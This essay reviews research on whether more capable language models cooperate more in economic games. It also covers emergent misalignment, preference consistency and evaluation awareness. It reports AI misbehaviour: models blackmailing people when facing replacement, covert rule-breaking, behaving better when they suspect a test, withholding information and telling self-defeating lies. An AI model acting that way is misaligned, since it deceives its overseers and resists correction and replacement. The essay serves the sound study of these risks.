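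## Do more capable AI systems behave more cooperatively?

Steven Byrnes expects an AI that imitates people to be fairly decent and an AI that searches for whatever works to be ruthless. Economists' games offer a partial test, because language models can play them too, though for points instead of money. In experiments with models released up to early 2026, cooperation does not rise or fall steadily with ability. It seems to depend more on which company trained the model, what the researchers told it to aim for and how its partners played.

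### Does reasoning make models selfish?

Many of these experiments compare ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through problems at length in writing before they answer. This helps with mathematics, programming and planning, so reasoning models are more intelligent in the sense that they can achieve more goals.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used a public goods game. Each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a common pot, which the researchers double and divide equally among all four. If everyone contributes, each player ends with 200. If one player keeps the points while the others contribute, that player ends with 250 and the others with 150 each. If nobody contributes, everyone stays at 100.

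OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, contributed in 96 of 100 single-round games. Li and Shirado then had it work through the decision in steps. With five or six steps, its rate of contributing fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it contributed only 33% of the time. Asking it to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect. The model hadn't changed, so the extra reasoning must have made the difference. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last of them was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". In that trial, at least, the steps assumed a selfish aim before the model reached a decision.

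The researchers also compared ordinary and reasoning models from four companies. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 trials, and how many of its 100 points it gave to a partner who had no points and no say in the split.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 96 | 50 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 16 | 20 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | 100 | 47 |
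| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 3 | 2 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 23 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 99 | 41 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 96 | 93 | 32 |

In every model family, the version with reasoning cooperated less, but the size of the difference varied widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changed, and it is the only model in the table whose reasoning users can switch on or off. The other pairs compare separate models, which may differ in more than reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning.

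Li and Shirado took their paper's title from the experiment by Rand, Greene and Nowak, and write that the models' behaviour parallels a human tendency to give on impulse and become greedy on reflection. When 21 laboratories repeated that experiment, they found almost no such tendency in people. The models did cooperate less, but this may not correspond to anything in humans.

The drop is also hard to interpret. Students in economics experiments take home the money they earn, but a model has no use for points, and the instructions did not specify a goal. The model may have treated the question as an exercise in game theory, where the textbook answer is to defect.

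In a repeated version of the game, groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points over ten rounds, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions, but the more o1 players a group had, the less it earned in total. At Warwick, abler students were better at keeping cooperation going, which seems to be the opposite result. But those students knew there was a 75% chance of another round, while Li and Shirado told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, so o1 had less reason to expect that contributing would benefit it.

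In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play a longer game of 15 rounds. In each round an agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and shared out. If all seven used the same pool, a contributor got back only about 0.23 tokens for each one put in. Agents could also join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another.

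The four ordinary models averaged contributions of between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens and never gave 5 or fewer. The reasoning models averaged between 5.4 and 12.6, and OpenAI's o1-mini gave 5 or fewer 69% of the time. Human volunteers in an earlier experiment of the same kind averaged 18.3.

The title *Corrupted by Reasoning* is too strong for these results. The reasoning model o3-mini has three settings for reasoning effort, and its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens on the lowest to 11.1 on the middle and 12.6 on the highest. The figure for the highest setting comes from a single run, so the rise may be chance, but it does not suggest that more reasoning made the model contribute less. DeepSeek-V3, which defected in 97 of Li and Shirado's 100 prisoner's dilemmas, gave a generous 14.3 tokens here.

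The contrast between reasoning models and ordinary ones is even weaker among newer models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller Qwen model and the older GPT-4o in four kinds of dilemma. When they played only once, all the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they used reasoning, while GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that companies now train ordinary models on text written by reasoning models, which leads the ordinary models to behave the same way.

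The fairest way to isolate the effect of reasoning is to compare a model with itself. Five such comparisons are available, two of them from a large study by Felipe Affonso.

| Model | Cooperation without reasoning | Cooperation with reasoning | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 15 written steps | 96% | 33% | Li and Shirado |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | 93% | Li and Shirado |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 26.5% | Affonso |
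| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39–40% | 39–40% | Affonso |
| Gemini 3 Flash | almost never | almost never | Tewolde and colleagues |

Only GPT-4o shows a large effect. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated so little to begin with that its cooperation could hardly have fallen much. Reasoning can make a model less cooperative, but not reliably.

### When cooperation pays

Tewolde and colleagues instructed every model to maximise its own points, so a model that defects is doing what it was asked to do. This makes their experiment a poor test of whether models care about others, though it is a good test of whether they recognise when cooperation is in their interest.

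The researchers added arrangements under which a selfish player could gain by cooperating. In one, players met repeatedly. In another, they changed partners but could see how each new partner had behaved. In others, they could let a mediator with a published plan decide for them, or sign a contract that moved points between them.

A contract can make cooperation the better choice even for a player who cares only about points. In the prisoner's dilemma that the researchers used, a player gets 3 points for defecting against a cooperator, 2 when both cooperate, 1 when both defect and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Suppose the players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must give the cooperator 2 points. Cooperating then earns 2 points whatever the other player does, and defecting earns 1.

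The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. The last column shows the results for a simulated population in which users keep switching to whichever models earn more.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, with their past behaviour on record | 23–32% | not calculated |
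| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Competition thus spread cooperation where it benefited the cooperators and eliminated it elsewhere. In their written reasoning, the models mostly justified cooperating by their own gain. This supports the claim that intelligence gives even a selfish agent a reason to cooperate, but only under conditions like these, where someone enforced the contracts and each player had something to lose. A model much stronger than its partners might refuse to sign a contract.

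The models also responded inconsistently to these incentives. When partners changed, the models cooperated more if further rounds were less likely, even though a good reputation is less valuable when fewer rounds are expected.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) describes another selfish reason to cooperate. In a single prisoner's dilemma, eight of nine models defected essentially every time. But when the researchers told them how similar the other player was to them, six of the nine cooperated more as the similarity rose, from never at 0% to always at 100%. If two players are certain to choose alike, they will either both cooperate or both defect, and each does better if both cooperate. A model that reasons this way may cooperate with copies of itself while treating people no better. One of the exceptions, a Claude model, cooperated most, at 70%, when the similarity was 80%, and not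 at all when it was 100%.

### The developer matters more than size

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven companies in 38 games. The models performed fairly similarly in games that test how well players coordinate or think ahead, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company that made a model predicted its cooperation better than the model's size, generation or use of reasoning did.

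Cooperation moved in opposite directions over time at OpenAI and Google. Among OpenAI's small "Mini" models, it fell from 50% in the GPT-4o generation to 39% in GPT-4.1 and 6% in GPT-5. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8% in Gemini 2.0 to 57% in Gemini 3. Both companies' models became more capable over these generations, so if capability determined cooperation, the two trends should have gone the same way.

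Larger models, however, cooperated more. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, far more than the small GPT-5 models, and Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 30 percentage points more than its small ones. Affonso takes this as a sign that larger models have more capacity to absorb cooperative norms. But he tested nine of the larger models only against fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the partner's last move, while the smaller ones also played one another. Part of the gap may therefore come from differences in their partners. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected, so its overall rate depends heavily on how its partners play. The larger models also played each pairing only once.

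Affonso's last-round results come closest to testing motive. The models knew that each game had ten rounds, so nobody could punish a defection in the tenth. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and still more than half the time in the ninth, then defected every time in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 also became less cooperative over the game but still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10% to 20% typically for humans.

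Gemini 3 Pro therefore behaved like a sociopath who keeps his bargains until they stop benefiting him. Both it and the Claude model are highly capable, so ability alone can't explain why they behaved differently at the end. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, and points out that it mentioned fairness in its written reasoning even at the end. He also admits that Claude may just not have been inclined to work backwards from the last round. Cooperation may look the same whether a model declines to cheat or fails to notice that it could.

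A newer comparison suggests that such failures do occur. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds against scripted partners. As a check, they included a "harmony game", in which a player earns more by cooperating, whatever the partner does. The newer models, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, cooperated in it nearly every time. The older ones, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, cooperated less reliably, so some of their defections in other games may have been mistakes. In the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, some of the newer models kept cooperating and others systematically defected.

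The same model can also look generous in one experiment and selfish in another, so a stable trait of kindness or selfishness can't explain all its results. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B cooperated every time in the prisoner's dilemmas in *The Memory Curse* (2026), which it played without explicit reasoning. It gave 18.7 of its 20 tokens in the game run by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. In Affonso's games, it cooperated only 14% of the time when its partner had just cooperated and 22% when its partner had just defected.

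Groups of models don't follow human patterns either. People's contributions to a common pot usually shrink over the rounds. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), seven of eleven models ended up contributing more than at the start, three the same and one less. The chance to punish free-riders usually makes people contribute more, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that could be compared with and without it. The models bought punishment in a median of 97% of runs, although two never bought it. Contributions fell furthest among the models that spent most on punishment. These results are a reason not to interpret a model's score as if it came from a person.

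### Helping when it costs nothing

In a dilemma, a player gains something by defecting. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed that incentive in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. Ten copies of a model worked on separate tasks for 20 rounds. Each task required several pieces of information that other agents held, and agents lost nothing by sending it. The researchers told every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. The best policy was to ask for what one needed, answer every request and submit finished work at once. A simple program that did this completed 204 tasks.

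Among eight models, the correlation between performance and general ability was 0.16. Yadav and colleagues conclude that capability does not predict cooperation, but eight models are too few to show this, since the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. They also measured ability with a ranking based on which answers users prefer, which is a rough guide to intelligence.

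Differences between individual models are more informative. To find out why some did badly, the researchers had software do half of the agents' work. First it made all the requests, so the agents mainly had to share. Then it answered all the requests, so they mainly had to ask and submit. The table shows each model's output as a proportion of the simple program's.

| Model | Doing everything itself | Software makes the requests | Software answers the requests |
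|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

OpenAI's o3 could do the tasks, since it reached 95% when it didn't have to rely on its copies to share. The private notes that agents wrote before acting suggest that some deliberately withheld information. A small bonus for sharing improved the results of such models.

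The weaker o3-mini's results are harder to interpret. When o3-mini agents did everything themselves, they answered 95% of the requests they received, but their output collapsed when software made the requests. The stream of automatic requests may have changed their behaviour for reasons that have little to do with willingness to help. But o3 did badly without any such interference, so its failure is a clear case of a capable model not cooperating when it had been told to and had nothing to lose by doing so.

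Some models also tell lies that leave both themselves and the group worse off. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that, averaged across six games, the rate of these lies ranged from 3% for GPT-5 to 14% for DeepSeek-v3.2. A selfish player who understood the game would never tell such a lie. In the Qwen family, the much larger model did so about as often as the smaller one, at 11% and 10% respectively.

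### Do failures become more systematic?

A model might harm people because it steadily pursues a bad goal, as a calculating sociopath does, or because it behaves erratically, more like an exhausted nurse who gives the wrong dose.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which kind of failure is more common. They gave models the same question many times and divided the error into two parts:

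error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always outputs 103 has an average squared error of 9, all from bias, while a model that outputs 97 or 103 equally often has the same error, all from variance. Incoherence is the proportion of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model improves. If a weak model outputs 100 or 104 equally often, its average is 102, and bias² and variance are both 4, so its error is 50% incoherent. If a better model outputs 99.5 or 101.5 equally often, bias² is 0.25 and variance is 1. Its total error is 1.25 instead of 8, but 80% of it is incoherent.

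Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more incoherent its errors became. This was true even among a model's attempts at the same question, so the pattern isn't just a result of harder questions taking longer.

As Qwen3 models grew larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but more scattered on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a target. Larger versions learned the target's location more quickly than they learned to keep moving towards it without wandering.

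Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to fail more like an industrial accident than like a determined enemy. This is only partly reassuring about schemers, because every task they scored in this way had a known right answer, which they believe matched what the models' training had rewarded. They warn that where training rewards the wrong thing, consistent error could come to dominate as models improve. In Byrnes's example of the customer survey, a system that learned to falsify the results would get better at it with practice. The researchers also tested models on particular questions and programming jobs, and did not look for a hidden goal that a model might pursue across many of them.

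In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as receiving money or saving someone's life. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, for example, has circular preferences if they also prefer water to tea. More capable models had fewer such circles, and a single ranking of outcomes predicted their choices better.

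Preferences can be consistent without being good. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in some countries more than in others, and more capable models tended to be more opposed to having their values changed.

The two findings are compatible, because choosing once between two described outcomes is very different from carrying out a long series of actions. A person can know what they want and still make mistakes in a plan with fifty steps. If models become reliable over long tasks, any consistent preferences they have will matter more. But Mazeika and colleagues forced the models to choose between hypothetical outcomes, and those choices may not predict what a model does when it is carrying out a task.

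### From bad code to bad character

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a small amount of bad training could change a model's behavior on subjects far from the training. They trained GPT-4o further on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't warn the user. The examples didn't mention ethics or politics. Afterwards, the model gave malicious answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original model gave no such answers. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

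They also trained a model on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That model did not become malicious, so the code alone can't have caused the change. The change apparently depended on what the code implied about the assistant who wrote it.

A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model has learned from human writing that 2% of programmers are malicious, that they slip in security flaws half the time, and that other programmers do so by accident 1% of the time. After one flawed program, the chance that its author is malicious rises from 2% to about 51%:

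(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.51.

After a second flaw, the chance that the author is malicious is about 98%. A model that learns to write like this author may also learn to answer other questions as a malicious person would. But if the user asked for the flaws, an honest teacher would have supplied them too, so they are not evidence about the author's character, and the chance stays at 2%.

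Later work found signs of something like this inside the models. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a pattern of internal activity became stronger in models with emergent misalignment. In ordinary text, the same pattern was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned one behave better. Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, found similar patterns in two smaller models for traits they called evil, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. Shifts along these patterns during training helped predict how a model's character would change.

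This gives some basis for comparing systems trained on human writing to sociopaths. In people, callousness, lying and rule-breaking tend to go together, and authors tend to combine them in their villains. A model that learns from this writing can acquire all three traits even when its training rewards only one.

Betley's model resembles sociopaths as people write about them. Someone with psychopathic traits usually hides his contempt for others if he wants to get on, whereas the model wrote openly that humans should be slaves. Its kind of misbehaviour was also much easier to correct than psychopathy is to treat. The OpenAI researchers restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples. The same mechanism may help developers, since training a model to be honest in one kind of work might make it more honest in others.

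Emergent misalignment does not simply grow with intelligence. Betley and colleagues saw much less of it in the smaller GPT-4o mini, but later researchers produced it in models hundreds of times smaller than the largest models by training them on bad medical advice. In these experiments, the training data made the model malicious, whatever its ability.

### Why it is hard to separate ability from training

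A new model usually differs from its predecessor in more than capability. de Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the generations they compared also differ in size, training data, safety work and the use of human feedback. If a company improves a model's reasoning and conduct in the same year, both will improve together even if neither affects the other. If it trains the model heavily on tasks that reward only results, ability may rise while conduct gets worse. Either trend would reflect the company's choices, and a different company could reverse it, as the opposite trends at OpenAI and Google suggest.

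Models may also recognise famous games. The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is one reason models did best in it. Li and Shirado did not mention repeated rounds, partly because a model may have read that cooperation works well in repeated games. Affonso replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with random letters, though a capable model could still identify the game from its payoffs. A more capable model is more likely to know the literature, so its answer may reflect what it has read about such games rather than how it would treat a business partner.

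This problem is worse in tests of serious misconduct. In 2025, Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies where they faced replacement or had goals that conflicted with the company's. Some took unauthorised harmful actions, including blackmail. In one variant, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in 55% of the runs in which it said it believed the situation was real, but in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. The difference is very large, but it may have other causes, because the beliefs were not assigned at random.

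Apollo Research and OpenAI found more direct evidence the same year when they trained OpenAI's o3 not to break rules covertly. Its rate of covert rule-breaking in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and further experiments indicated that this awareness caused some of its good behaviour.

Suppose two models both misbehave 20% of the time when they think a situation is real and 2% of the time when they suspect a test. The weaker one recognises 10% of tests and the stronger one 80%. Evaluators will see misconduct rates of

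0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 2% = 18.2% for the weaker model, and

0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6% for the stronger one.

The stronger model seems more than three times as well behaved in tests, although both models would act identically in real use. A company could honestly report that more capable models behave better when they have only become better at spotting tests.

A better experiment would start with models of several sizes trained on the same text. Researchers would give some models of each size the same training in good character and leave the others without it, then have all of them play the same partners in situations they couldn't tell from ordinary work. If the larger models cooperated more even without character training, ability would explain some of the cooperation. Companies that build these systems could run such an experiment, although it gets harder to keep models from recognizing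 a test as the models improve.
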